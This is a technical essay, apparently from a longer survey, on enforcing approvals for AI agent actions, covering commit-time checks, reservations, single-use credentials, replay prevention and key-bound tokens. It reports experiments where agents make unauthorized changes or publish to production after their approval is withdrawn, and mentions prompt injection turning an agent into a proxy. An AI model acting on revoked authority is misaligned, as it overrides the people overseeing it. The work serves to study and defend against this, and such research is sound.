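### Seventeen faults in three products

Santos-Grueiro's 17 advisories include both kinds of failure. In 12 of them, the approval never covered the action. In some of these, the product ran a command on a different machine from the approved one, or with arguments that the approval screen hadn't shown. In the other five, the approval covered the action at first, but something changed before the product carried it out. For example, someone rewrote an approved script, or tightened the policy while an approved action waited in a queue.

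The vendors classified four of those five advisories as time-of-check to time-of-use faults, but none of the other 12. A company that tests only for changes after approval would therefore miss the larger group. The proportions may not hold elsewhere, since 13 of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw.

Each vendor's fix checks one fact, such as whether a script still matches the approved version. This corrects the known flaw but doesn't detect changes to other facts that may later prove important.

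### Five kinds of evidence

Santos-Grueiro instead proposes a general rule, commit-time authorization, which requires the target service to have complete, current evidence for the exact action at the moment it commits the change. There are five kinds of evidence, shown here with invented entries for batch-07.

| Evidence | What must be true | For batch-07 |
|---|---|---|
| **Grant** | A live approval covers the exact action | The evaluators approved this termination and nobody has withdrawn the approval |
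| **Premises** | The facts behind the approval still hold | The server has no traffic |
| **Dependencies** | Any earlier steps are complete | The backup service has copied the disk |
| **Binding** | The command matches the approved action | The command, in canonical form, is to terminate batch-07 |
| **Eligibility** | The path to the action is still open | Nobody has cancelled the task the agent is working on |

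A policy must require a grant and a binding, but it can leave out the other three where they don't apply. Whoever has authority over a fact supplies the evidence for it. The agent may pass on a reference to that evidence, but it can't write or alter any evidence itself.

He and Yu's boundary includes many of the same requirements. The main addition to theirs is that the grant must still be in force, since He and Yu don't list a withdrawn approval among the broker's reasons to refuse a command.

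### Why the evidence must belong together

Checking each kind of evidence separately isn't enough. For example, the approval service gives approval 3 for a change to a ticket in a company's tracking system while the ticket is at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. The service gives approval 4 for the change at version 8 but later withdraws it, so the only approval still in force is approval 3, which was given for version 7.

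| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Grant** | Live | Withdrawn |
| **Ticket version it was given for** | 7, out of date | 8, current |

Neither approval permits the change now. But a program that checks separately for any live grant and any evidence matching the current version will find the grant from approval 3 and the version from approval 4, and it will allow the change. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and current, yet no live approval covers the ticket at version 8.

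The mistake is in the order of two logical quantifiers. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of available justifications, and let $J_k$ be the evidence of kind $k$ in justification $J$. The faulty program checks

$$\forall k\ \exists J \in \mathcal{C}:\ J_k \text{ is valid now}$$

which means that for each kind of evidence, some justification supplies it. The correct check is

$$\exists J \in \mathcal{C}\ \forall k:\ J_k \text{ is valid now}$$

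which means that one justification supplies every kind the policy requires.

To enforce this, each piece of evidence carries the identifier of its justification, and the target service rejects any attempt to combine evidence with different identifiers. Santos-Grueiro used a proof-checking program to verify that, if the policy requires a version as a premise, an accepted justification always contains a live grant given at the current version. The proof assumes that no two justifications share an identifier and that the services issue evidence honestly. It covers a mathematical model of the system, not the Python programs used in the experiments.

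A simpler solution to the ticket's problem is to write the version into the grant so that the two can't be separated. He and Yu's credential has a similar protection, because its limits all come from one Justification Proof. The risk is greater when a broker combines approvals and facts from several systems. How often this goes wrong in practice is unknown. Combined evidence appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, and in none of the 17 advisories.

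The rule also prevents some needless refusals. If two people have each approved the same change and one withdraws their approval, the other approval is still enough to justify the change, so it can go ahead.

### Checking and acting in one step

A correct check can still be out of date by the time the change happens. If one service holds both the approvals and the tickets, it can lock the records, check them, make the change and release the lock as one indivisible, or atomic, operation. Nobody can then withdraw the approval between the check and the change.

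This is harder when approvals and tickets belong to different services, because a lock on the ticket doesn't stop anyone from withdrawing the approval. Santos-Grueiro handles this case with a reservation, a short-lived permission that the approval service issues after checking the justification. The reservation names the approval, the exact change, the ticket's version, an expiry time and a single-use number. The ticket service checks the reservation, uses it up and makes the change in one atomic operation. If the ticket's version no longer matches, the service rejects the change.

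The reservation is itself a small single-action credential, and withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel it. If it lasts for a time $\tau$ and each service's clock may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the change can happen as late as

$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

after the approval service issued the reservation. With a 10-second reservation and clocks accurate to 0.05 seconds, that is 10.1 seconds. The reservation also survives a cancelled task or a dependency that stops being complete. A company that needs withdrawals to take effect immediately must either make reservations revocable or have the two services coordinate each change.

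A very short reservation reduces this risk but may expire before anyone can use it. On a desktop computer where 16 workers shared one client program, almost no changes finished within 100 milliseconds, because the client alone took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a reservation after receiving it. On cloud machines where each worker had its own program, more than 95% of changes finished in time when the workers changed different tickets. When all 16 tried to change the same ticket, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because the ticket's version had changed.

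Santos-Grueiro compared the reservation with simpler precautions in a test with separate approval and ticket services. The approval was withdrawn just after a successful check, while the ticket stayed unchanged. One precaution checked the ticket's version as part of the change, another had the client recheck both services, and a third rechecked them just before the change without a lock. All three let the unauthorized change through in all 15 runs. The reservation design stopped it every time because the approval service refused to issue a reservation once the approval was withdrawn. Withdrawal after a reservation had been issued is less well tested, since Santos-Grueiro tried it only with a simulated clock.

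CommitGate, the program that selects a complete justification, adds little delay. It added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check. The whole process, including the reservation and the change, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate accounted for less than one of those on average. These figures compare it with a simpler program enforcing the same rules, so they don't measure how much time such checks would add to a system that has none. But even 57 milliseconds would hardly matter for a termination that has already waited for a vote.

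### What agents do when their authority changes

Santos-Grueiro tested whether an agent would notice that its approval was no longer valid and stop. The test used five models on 18 tasks, in which an agent prepared a change and then made it. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held. Partway through, the experimenter withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions.

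Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an unauthorized change when the target service didn't enforce the rule. Each figure is out of 36 runs unless otherwise noted.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 34 | 10 | 32 |
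| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 30 | 0 | 22 |

(Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filter refused some of the requests as possible cyber misuse.)

The first column makes the agents look worse than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent could not have detected the change with its ordinary tools, so it could not finish the task without breaking the rule. The other 14 runs are a fairer test, because the agent could have detected the change by reading the data again. GPT still made unauthorized changes in 8 of these runs and Gemma in 13.

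Notices worked well for the three stronger models. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the preparation and the change together, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12, and Qwen in none.

A second experiment gave each model an explicit warning that the evidence for an action was no longer valid, and asked it whether to proceed or abort. Qwen proceeded in 207 of 215 cases. GPT proceeded in only four, but it also aborted all 54 harmless actions that carried no warning. The models couldn't recheck anything, which may have made them more cautious. Even so, an agent that also refuses harmless actions can't replace a check at the target service.

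Ordinary measures of success can completely miss unauthorized changes. Santos-Grueiro ran three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a common test of agents, and withdrew permission immediately before the first change. Four of the models still made the change in all three tasks, and the official scoring program gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

### Enforcement in existing agent software

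An agent can't respond to a change that happens after its last chance to act. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has a component that pauses a proposed action until a person approves it, then carries it out without rereading the facts or giving the model another turn. In 23 runs where the facts changed during the pause, the component made 28 unauthorized changes. In matching runs, an added check blocked all 28.

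In one LangChain case, an approval went out of date without anyone interfering. All five models sent two changes to the same ticket in one message, and a person approved both while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval no longer matched the ticket. LangChain still made the second change unless the added check was in place to refuse it.

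That refusal is useful only if the two changes conflict. The policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so it also refused changes after someone had edited a field the agent had never read. Likewise, a rule that batch-07's entire record must stay the same would block its termination if somebody had corrected a label. The premises should therefore name only the facts the approval depends on.

An experiment with OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, followed two bug fixes from editing to publication. After the agent had read its approval to publish to production, the experimenter withdrew the approval without telling the agent. When the release service didn't check the approval, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 of their runs, and the code passed its tests every time. With the check in place, none of the 12 runs reached production. In 11, the agent published instead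 to a staging environment, for which it had a separate approval, and in one it stopped.

This is a good outcome, although the instructions told the agents to use staging if they lost production approval. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing anything, so we can't tell much from their results about how they would handle a refusal.

In all these experiments, the lack of unauthorized changes under protection is less impressive than it sounds because the services enforced the same rule that the experimenter used to define "unauthorized." The results show that the rule can work with existing software, but not that a company will write the right rule.

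### Comparing the outgoing action with the approved one

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower protection for agents that use a web browser. A person sees a card showing the details of the pending action, such as a payment's recipient and amount. Trusted code reads these details from the web form itself, because the model's description and the page's labels may be misleading.

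The design also includes execution binding, in which the browser records the critical details when the person approves the action. Just before sending the request, the browser reads the details again and compares them with the record. It ignores differences in spacing or capitalization, but if the recipient or amount has changed, it cancels the action and shows the card again.

This check catches a changed action whether the cause is an attack or a fault. It doesn't establish whether the payment is still a good idea. It also covers only the type of action, its destination, the recipient and the amount, so a changed payment date could pass. A digest of the complete call, like the one in Coetzee's tokens, would be stricter.

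Across the tests with open and commercial models, attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without confirmation, 72% with an ordinary confirmation message, and none with the card. A simulated person made the decisions and refused everything the card marked as high risk, which real people wouldn't do so reliably. Execution binding depends less on reliable refusals because it acts after the person has approved. In the one scenario designed to test it, a page changed the payment's recipient after approval, and the browser cancelled the payment. Irshad and colleagues leave systematic tests with changing pages to future work.

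### Where to put the check

Software often saves an approved action, reloads it, and translates it into another format before executing it. Each step can change the action, so the version checked early on may differ from the one that runs. In *From Approval to Execution*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven repairs on each of four models of this process, for a total of 28 cases.

A final check blocked every unauthorized change in all four models when it was atomic with the action, but the same check failed in all four when there was a gap between it and the action. Checking or freezing only the first version of the action worked in two models and failed in the other two, where a later step read data that could still change.

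Keeping an unchangeable copy of everything the check examined, and executing the action from that copy, also works. In existing agent software, five repairs based on one of these two methods prevented all 60 unauthorized actions tested, while the approved actions still ran.

Zhu and colleagues predicted the result of each of the 28 cases before running it, and every prediction was correct. But they wrote the four models themselves, so these results are better evidence that they understand the mechanism than that most real products follow it. Two reviewers also examined four existing products for the study. They took a median of 63 minutes per product, and each assigned a definite model to only one of the four.

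An unchangeable copy keeps the approved action from being altered, but the facts outside it can still change. For example, the broker can keep exact copies of "terminate batch-07" and the measurement "no traffic at 14:01", and the server may still become busy a second later.

### Traffic at the last moment

Suppose the broker checks batch-07 at 14:01, finds no traffic, and sends the termination command. A customer's order then reaches the server before the command takes effect.

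He and Yu's final check makes this less likely but can't rule it out. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) shorten a similar gap between an agent's tool calls. They combine a check and the action that relies on it into a single tool, which removes the model's thinking time between the two. This cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds. They call the combined tool atomic, but they describe nothing that would prevent the facts from changing during the remaining gap.

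If traffic reaches an idle server at random, once a day on average, the chance that it first arrives during a 1.77-second gap is about one in 49,000. For a 0.08-second gap, the chance is about one in a million. Those odds are probably good enough against accidents, but they are much less reassuring against an attacker, who may be able to influence when the traffic arrives.

| Design | Effect on the gap between the traffic check and the termination |
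|---|---|
| **He and Yu's final check** | Shortens it |
| **Lilienthal and Hong's combined tool** | Shortens it |
| **Execution binding** | None, because it compares the command and doesn't look at the traffic |
| **Reservation** | None, unless the target service also checks the traffic as it terminates the server |
| **Commit-time authorization** | Closes it if the target service checks the traffic and terminates the server in one atomic operation |

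Commit-time authorization is therefore the only one of these designs that can close the gap, but its condition is hard to meet for batch-07. The broker can't make the operation atomic from outside. The cloud provider would have to measure the traffic and hold back new requests while it terminated the server, and AWS's permission check doesn't normally consider traffic.

A company can get much the same protection by stopping the traffic first. The broker would block new connections to batch-07, wait for any work in progress to finish, check that the server was idle, and then terminate it. The block acts as a lock because it keeps the server from becoming busy between the check and the termination. It has to cover every route to the server and any scheduled jobs the server starts itself. It also needs its own approval, since cutting off a server can cause an outage, but it is easy to reverse,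 unlike the termination.

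## What single use requires

If the agent sends the approved termination of batch-07 twice between 14:00 and 14:05, both commands match its credential. The boundary that He and Yu define limits the action, the resources, the time and the obligations, but not the number of uses. Their broker refuses a command that breaks any of these limits, but an exact repeat breaks none. They probably intend a single use, because their formal model shows one execution for each approval, but the broker's check doesn't enforce it. Their 300 boundary tests couldn't have exposed the omission, because none repeated a command that the credential still allowed.

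### When a repeat does harm

Terminating a server twice is harmless, because the server is already gone when the second command runs. But if the evaluators approve adding ten servers to a group of four before a sale and the command runs twice, the company has 24 servers and pays for ten that it doesn't need.

An operation is idempotent if carrying it out twice has the same result as carrying it out once. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* lists TerminateInstances, which deletes servers, as idempotent by default. RunInstances, which starts new servers, is idempotent only if the caller adds an identifier to the request.

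Sometimes a company can avoid the problem by rewording the command. For example, it can replace "add ten servers" with "set the group to 14 servers", which is idempotent. But if an engineer has raised the number to 20 before a late repeat arrives, the repeat removes six servers. A limit on uses is therefore worth having for idempotent commands too.

### One token, one approval, one effect

"Single use" can mean that a token works once, that an approval leads to one action, or that the action takes effect once. A system can achieve one of these without the others.

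Suppose the agent uses its token for the ten servers, and the broker marks the token as used. If the agent can get a new token with the same approval, it can add ten more servers without using any token twice. Now suppose the broker allows only one token for each approval. The broker sends the command to AWS, gets no reply, and sends it again. If AWS carries out both commands, the company will have 24 servers even though the agent used only one token and one approval.

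### Why a token can't count its own uses

A signature shows that a token is genuine and unaltered, but it remains valid when the token is presented again. Many tokens contain a nonce, a number that appears in no other token, but this prevents reuse only if the verifier records which nonces it has already accepted.

When several verifiers can accept the same token, verifying it offline cannot by itself enforce single use. Offline verification uses only the token, a key, a clock and the verifier's own records. He and Yu's broker, for example, runs as three copies. Suppose the agent presents one token to two of them, and both verify it offline. Each copy has the same information it would have if the other had received nothing. Each has to accept a valid token the first time, or the token would be useless, so both accept it. No token format can prevent this, because the token doesn't contain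 the other copy's decision. The verifiers need a shared record, or each token has to name the one verifier that may accept it.

Bowers, Bauer and colleagues (2007), in *Consumable Credentials in Linear-Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, faced this problem in proof-carrying authorization, where the requester proves that a policy permits access. In ordinary logic a premise can serve any number of times. Linear logic treats some premises as resources that a proof uses up. Bowers and colleagues write

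$$\Gamma;\, \Delta \vdash F$$

to mean that $F$ follows if the proof uses each premise in $\Delta$ exactly once and those in $\Gamma$ as often as it likes. If $\Delta$ contains $10, Alice can prove that she can pay for a $10 ticket or for a $10 meal, but not for both.

A proof checker can enforce single use within one proof, but it can't stop Alice from copying the credential into a second proof and showing that proof to somebody else. Each consumable credential therefore names a ratifier, an online service that counts the credential's uses. Alice finishes her proof and sends it to the ratifier, which checks that the credential has a use left, records the use, and signs a statement. The statement names the credential, the proof, and what the proof establishes, including a nonce, so Alice can't attach the statement to a different proof.

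Bowers and colleagues' system uses up credentials after the search for a proof and before the final check. The search tries many dead ends, so using up credentials during it would waste most of them. If the final check used them up, a proof's validity would depend on when it was checked, and nobody could tell whether it was valid just by examining it.

A proof may also need several consumable credentials with different ratifiers. In their example, someone pays for a film and then finds that the cinema has no seats. To prevent this, the ratifiers run a contract-signing protocol in which either all of them sign or none does. With $n$ ratifiers, this takes on the order of $n^3$ messages, which is tolerable because a typical proof needs at most two ratifiers. A later file system, which Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning describe in *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*,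 is simpler. It keeps the use-once certificates in a database and checks it when someone opens a file. They report no significant slowdown in practice.

Detecting a second use afterwards is easier than preventing it. Bowers and colleagues note that electronic cash schemes can identify people who spend the same money twice without any online server. Detection may be enough if a bank can recover the money, but it doesn't restore a database that the second use deleted.

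*From Intent to Execution Grant* presents EBL-Core, a specification for tracking whether a grant has been used. A grant for one exact action starts as Issued and ends as Consumed, Expired or Revoked. It can never return to Issued, and all changes to its state go through one authoritative record. If two requests to use a grant arrive together, the record puts them in order, and only the first can succeed. The same applies when someone revokes a grant just as the agent tries to use it.

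In each of 100 trials, a test program made 32 simultaneous requests to use one grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, it tried to use and revoke a grant at the same time, and no action took effect after a successful revocation. The grants and the test action were in the memory of a single program, which held a lock while it used up the grant and carried out the action. The trials therefore confirm that the rule works in the easiest setting, but they don't cover a crash, or an action at a cloud provider that no local lock can control.

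### Semantic replay

Making a token single-use doesn't stop an agent from acting on the same approval more than once. Xu and colleagues describe a user who confirms a $500 transfer. The agent receives a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost, so the agent requests the same transfer again. Because the first token has been used, the issuer creates another, and the agent sends a second $500 even though each token was used only once.

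Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. (*From Intent to Execution Grant* uses the phrase for something unrelated, recomputing a decision to check it.) An attacker can cause semantic replay by making an agent repeat itself, but it can also happen without one, when an agent replans, restarts after a crash, or hands its task to a second agent that makes the same request.

CapLease, which Xu and colleagues published in August 2026, prevents semantic replay by keeping a record of the authorization that doesn't depend on any token:

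$$\alpha = (\sigma, e, b)$$

Here $\sigma$ identifies the action by its user, operation, complete arguments and target. The confirmation event $e$ is the occasion on which the user approved the action, and $b$ is the number of times the agent may carry it out, usually one. The database accepts only one record for any pair of $\sigma$ and $e$. An agent that asks again under the same confirmation gets the existing record back, with its remaining uses. Starting a new session or switching to another agent doesn't create a new record.

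A user who wants to send another $500 can confirm again, which produces a new $e$ and a new record. The system must therefore give each confirmation a single identifier, even if the message carrying it arrives several times, because a second identifier would create a second authorization. CapLease must also recognize when two differently written calls are the same action. Its rules for individual tools usually do this, but sometimes fail.

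### A lost reply, step by step

A use in CapLease is issued when it is available, prepared when the system has claimed it and may have sent the command, and committed when the target service has confirmed the action. EBL-Core has no middle state because it requires the system to use up the grant and make the change in one indivisible step. A company's broker and AWS can't normally share such a step, so the record has to allow for a period in which nobody knows what happened.

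With CapLease's record added to the broker, the order for ten servers would go like this if AWS's reply got lost.

1. **Issue.** The evaluators approve the order, and the database creates a record in the state Issued.
2. **Prepare.** The broker changes the state to Prepared in one atomic operation. If two copies of the broker try this at once, only one succeeds. The broker also computes an idempotency key, an identifier that it will attach to every attempt at this action.
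3. **Send.** The broker sends the command and the key to AWS. AWS starts ten servers, but its reply never arrives.
4. **Ask again.** The agent has heard nothing and requests the same action. The database returns the existing record, still Prepared.
5. **Retry.** The broker sends the command again with the same key. AWS recognizes the key and returns the earlier result without starting any servers.
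6. **Commit.** The broker checks that the receipt carries the same key and changes the state to Committed.

The key comes from a hash function $H$:

$$k = H(\nu \parallel j \parallel \text{tool})$$

Here $\nu$ is the record's number, and $j$ is the index of this use among those the record permits. Every retry therefore has the same key, even if the broker has restarted and lost all state except the database.

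The same procedure works if the broker crashes after step 2 but before sending the command. On recovery, it finds the state Prepared and sends the command with the key. AWS has no record of the key, so it starts the ten servers. The broker doesn't need to determine whether it crashed before or after sending the command.

Someone can withdraw the approval only while the use is still Issued. Once the use is Prepared, CapLease keeps using the existing key. CapLease checks the time limit before preparation, so a retry could go out after the credential has expired unless the company sets a separate deadline for retries.

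Retries are even riskier when an action is allowed only under a certain condition, such as a server having no traffic. Suppose the broker's first command to terminate batch-07 never reaches AWS, and the server then starts handling orders. A retry would terminate a server that is in use. The broker should therefore repeat the traffic check before each retry.

### What the target service has to do

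Step 5 works only because AWS recognizes the key. Without that, the broker faces an unpleasant choice when a reply goes missing. If it retries, the action may happen twice, and if it doesn't, the action may never happen. The database can't settle the matter, since it records what the broker did, not what AWS did. Xu and colleagues can therefore limit how many actions their system sends out, but limiting the effects depends on the target service. They prove

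$$N_{\text{effect}} \le N_{\text{admit}} \le N_{\text{issue}} \le b$$

where the three numbers count the effects, the uses that the system lets through and the uses that it makes available. The first inequality holds only if the target service treats commands with the same key as one command. When they tested a service that didn't, crashes between an action and its receipt led to duplicates, as they had expected.

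AWS calls its version of the key a client token. It can have up to 64 characters, the length of a SHA-256 digest in hexadecimal, so a broker could use CapLease's key directly. If a retry has the same token but different settings, such as another type of server, AWS normally does nothing or returns an error.

The region and the availability zone, a group of data centres within a region, are exceptions. According to AWS, repeating a request to start a server with the same token but in a different zone will start a second server. An agent that gets no answer might reasonably try another zone in case the first is having trouble. The approval should therefore specify the zone, and the broker should refuse a retry in any other.

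The caller also has to supply the token. If it doesn't, AWS generates a random one for the request. A new request would then get a different token, so AWS would treat the two as separate.

AWS often replies before it has finished the work, so even a Committed record may mean only that AWS has accepted the request. The broker would have to check separately whether the servers are running.

Some services accept no key. The broker can check whether the first command took effect before retrying, for example by searching for ten new servers with the label that command would have given them. This fails if the first command is slow, because the servers may appear after the search. For a payment or a deletion, it is usually safer to count the approval as used and ask a person to find out what happened. Schrock's spending budgets likewise count money as spent when the outcome is unknown.

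### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat high-risk actions when the outcome is uncertain. They tested three families of models on 282 actions with four types of uncertainty, and ran every combination three times. In 4,036 of the 10,152 resulting trajectories, or records of an agent's steps, the agent proposed an equivalent action again (39.8%).

| What went wrong | Agents that proposed the action again |
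|---|---|
| **Lost acknowledgement** | 58.0% |
| **Timeout** | 46.0% |
| **Ambiguous result** | 31.0% |
| **Delegation or restart** | 24.0% |

The overall rate ranged from 36% to 44% across model families, so the problem isn't limited to one model. But something went wrong in every trajectory, while most real actions get a clear reply. Suppose a company's agents make 200 changes a day and one acknowledgement in a thousand goes missing. If the agents repeat the change in 58% of those cases, the measured rate, they would repeat about 42 changes a year. So few repeats could go unnoticed, but they could be expensive if some of them are payments.

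These agents may not have been careless, since retrying is often the correct response to a failure. AWS recommends it after errors on its own servers. Agents trained never to repeat a command would leave some work undone, so it makes more sense to let them ask again and to make repeated requests harmless.

### What stopped the repeats

Xu and colleagues also compared controls on 282 constructed workflows. Each workflow tested four failures: an action that nobody should have authorized, an approved action whose parameters then changed, a new token for an approval already used, and a second use of the same token. The table shows how often the controls failed to stop each one.

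| Control | Unauthorized action | Changed parameters | New token, old approval | Same token twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Authority check only** | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Progent** | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| **PACT** | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| **AIRGuard** | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| **SUDP** | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **Use record only** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
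| **Authority check and CapLease** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Server Ledger** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are published systems that decide whether an agent may make a particular call. They aren't designed to count uses, so their 100% figures are expected and don't count against them. SUDP is the important comparison because it closely resembles a single-action credential: it issues a grant for one exact operation that works only once. It passed every test except the one that used a new token for an old approval, which it failed every time, so a company could adopt precise, single-use credentials and still pay the same bill twice.

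The perfect scores at the bottom are less impressive than they look, since Xu and colleagues designed both the workflows and the system that passes them. A system that records used approvals should be expected to reject them the second time. The crash tests are more informative, because such a system can easily lose those records when a program dies halfway through. Xu and colleagues ran 12,000 schedules of crashes and restarts, covering twelve points at which a process might fail. No used approval became available again, and no action happened twice, provided the target service recognized the key.

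In a separate test with approvals for one, two, five or ten uses, the agent could use the full allowance in all 1,128 legitimate cases, so the system wasn't simply refusing everything. The complete sequence from Issued to Committed took 0.92 milliseconds on average. A ledger shared by brokers in several data centres would probably be slower, because its copies have to agree before accepting a use.

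Server Ledger, in the last row, is a plain alternative that Xu and colleagues built for comparison. CapLease gives the agent a signed document that lists the action, the limits and the number of uses, while Server Ledger keeps these details on a server and gives the agent only a reference to them. Both use the same database rules and prevented every replay in the tests, so the protection comes from the shared record rather than the form of the credential. A signed document is still convenient when separate organizations need to inspect the limits, but a company with one broker could add a use record to that broker.

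Counting also works only if the system correctly identifies which actions to count. When Xu and colleagues deliberately put read-only labels on tools that make changes, 9,302 of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action.

### When the evaluators approve the same thing twice

In He and Yu's design, a use record doesn't prevent an agent from getting the same action authorized twice. An agent that gets no reply about its ten servers may submit a new proposal instead of asking for another credential. The system then draws up a new Justification Proof, and the evaluators vote again. Most of them are programs that answer in a fraction of a second, and they may well approve. CapLease would treat the approval as a new confirmation, and so as permission for ten more servers.

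The evaluators might not notice that the group already has 14 servers, because AWS can accept a request before completing it, and the company's inventory may update even later. If the new snapshot still shows four servers, the second proposal looks as reasonable as the first. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, especially one who approves nearly everything.

The broker has the missing information, because its record shows an identical action that is Prepared, with an unknown outcome. The system should search for such a record before it asks for any votes. If it finds one, it should finish the earlier action and give the agent that result. If the earlier action succeeded only minutes ago, the Justification Proof should include that fact so the evaluators can decide whether the company wants 20 new servers.

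## What non-transferable can mean

A use record ensures that the credential for terminating batch-07 works only once, but not that the right agent uses it. If somebody copies the credential from a log file and presents it first, that counts as the one permitted use, and the agent's own attempt fails.

He and Yu call their Execution Identity "non-transferable", which could mean that a copy of the credential doesn't work for anyone else, that the agent can't authorize another party to act in its place, or that the agent can't carry out the action on somebody else's behalf. They don't say which they mean, and they specify no way to tie the credential to its holder. The broker checks the command against the boundary but doesn't check who is presenting the credential. None of the tests they report has a second agent try to use the credential.

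### Binding the credential to a key

Most access tokens on the web are bearer credentials. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) lists ways they leak, such as through a malicious browser extension or a careless log entry, and notes that the service can't tell a thief from the legitimate client.

The usual remedy uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The holder signs messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard way to do this for OAuth, the framework that many web services use to issue access tokens. If He and Yu's broker used DPoP, the termination of batch-07 would go like this.

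1. **Create the keys.** The agent generates a key pair and keeps the private key to itself.
2. **Bind the credential.** The agent signs its request for the credential, which shows that it has the private key. The broker puts a digest of the public key into the credential and signs the whole.
3. **Sign a proof.** At 14:01 the agent writes a short message, called a DPoP proof, for this one request. It contains the public key, the type of request, the address it is going to, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the credential. The agent signs it with the private key.
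4. **Send everything.** The agent sends the command, the credential and the proof.
5. **Check.** The broker verifies the proof's signature and checks that the proof is recent and matches the request and the credential. It also computes the digest of the public key in the proof and compares it with the digest in the credential.

A thief who has only the credential fails the last comparison. The thief can sign a proof with a new key pair, but the digest of the new public key won't match the one in the credential, and changing the digest in the credential would invalidate the broker's signature.

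A thief who captures both the credential and the proof can resend them to the same address while the proof is still recent. The broker can prevent this by recording the identifiers of the proofs it has accepted, though its three copies would have to share the record. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which is probably where the agent names the server. That matters little here because the credential permits only batch-07, but it would matter if the credential left some parameters open.

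Mutual TLS, which the IETF standard RFC 8705 applied to OAuth in 2020, ties the credential to a connection instead. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the client does so too. The broker would put a digest of the agent's certificate in the credential and accept the credential only over a connection opened with that certificate.

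A thief then has no separate proof to capture, and the encryption protects the whole command, including its body. But many companies decrypt traffic at a machine in front of the service, so the service has to trust that machine to report which certificate the client used. A DPoP proof avoids this problem because it travels inside the request.

| What the attacker has | DPoP | Mutual TLS |
|---|---|---|
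| **The credential** | Fails | Fails |
| **The credential and a used proof** | Fails if the server records proofs, otherwise works briefly at the same address | Not applicable |
| **The credential and the private key** | Works | Works |
| **Control of the running agent** | Works | Works |

Such tokens protect against theft only if the thief doesn't get the key too, so the claim in the subtitle of WorkOS's article that they "make token theft a non-event" is too broad. An agent that keeps the token and the key in the same folder may well lose both at once. A security chip can stop anyone from copying the key, but it will sign whatever the agent's software sends it. Key binding therefore doesn't help against prompt injection, where the attacker works through the agent and needs neither the key nor the credential.

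Sharing a key has much the same effect as losing it. If a company installs the same key in twenty copies of an agent, any copy can use a credential issued to another, and the broker can't tell them apart.

### Keeping the credential away from the agent

A simpler protection is to let only the broker hold the credential, so the agent can't leak or lend it. The agent sends its command to the broker, which checks the command and carries it out using the credential.

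In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu give short-lived AWS tokens to separate programs that carry out approved actions, which keeps the authority to act inside the control system. The broker in their later prototype forwards the agent's commands, so the agent probably never receives the credential there either, but they don't say so outright. They should, because AWS's temporary keys are bearer credentials, which anyone who holds them can use.

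In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a payment system from their own company, ChainIT, that combines this separation with key binding. An agent gets a session credential that lets it collect evidence and propose payments, but the programs that send payments must not accept it as authority to pay. A second credential authorizes one exact payment, works once, and is valid only with the key for that session. The agent never gets unrestricted access to the payment account's credentials or final authority over execution.

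The agent still has to identify itself to the broker, and a thief who stole its login could trigger the approved termination of batch-07 or submit proposals in the agent's name. It therefore makes sense to bind the login to a key even when the broker keeps the credential. The broker also becomes a more valuable target. He and Yu assume that nobody compromises it.

### Acting for somebody else

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, distinguish a program's permission, which is what it may do to an object directly, from its authority, which includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, although nobody has changed any permissions. Alice is acting as his proxy. (They add that it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's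 principle of least privilege refers to permission or authority, and that the difference is enormous.)

No check on the credential can detect when Alice makes a request on Bob's behalf, because the request comes from Alice, with her own credential and key. Keeping the credential at the broker doesn't prevent this either, since Alice can still send the broker a command that Bob wants.

Capability theorists conclude from this that a rule against acting for others is usually unenforceable. The exception is when the parties are isolated from each other. Miller and colleagues separate Alice from Bob to stop her from passing him a capability, and this would also stop her from acting as his proxy if it cut off all communication between them. But an agent that reads support tickets, emails or web pages can't be isolated from the people who write them. Prompt injection makes such an agent act as a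 proxy for whoever wrote the text, as Alice does for Bob, but involuntarily.

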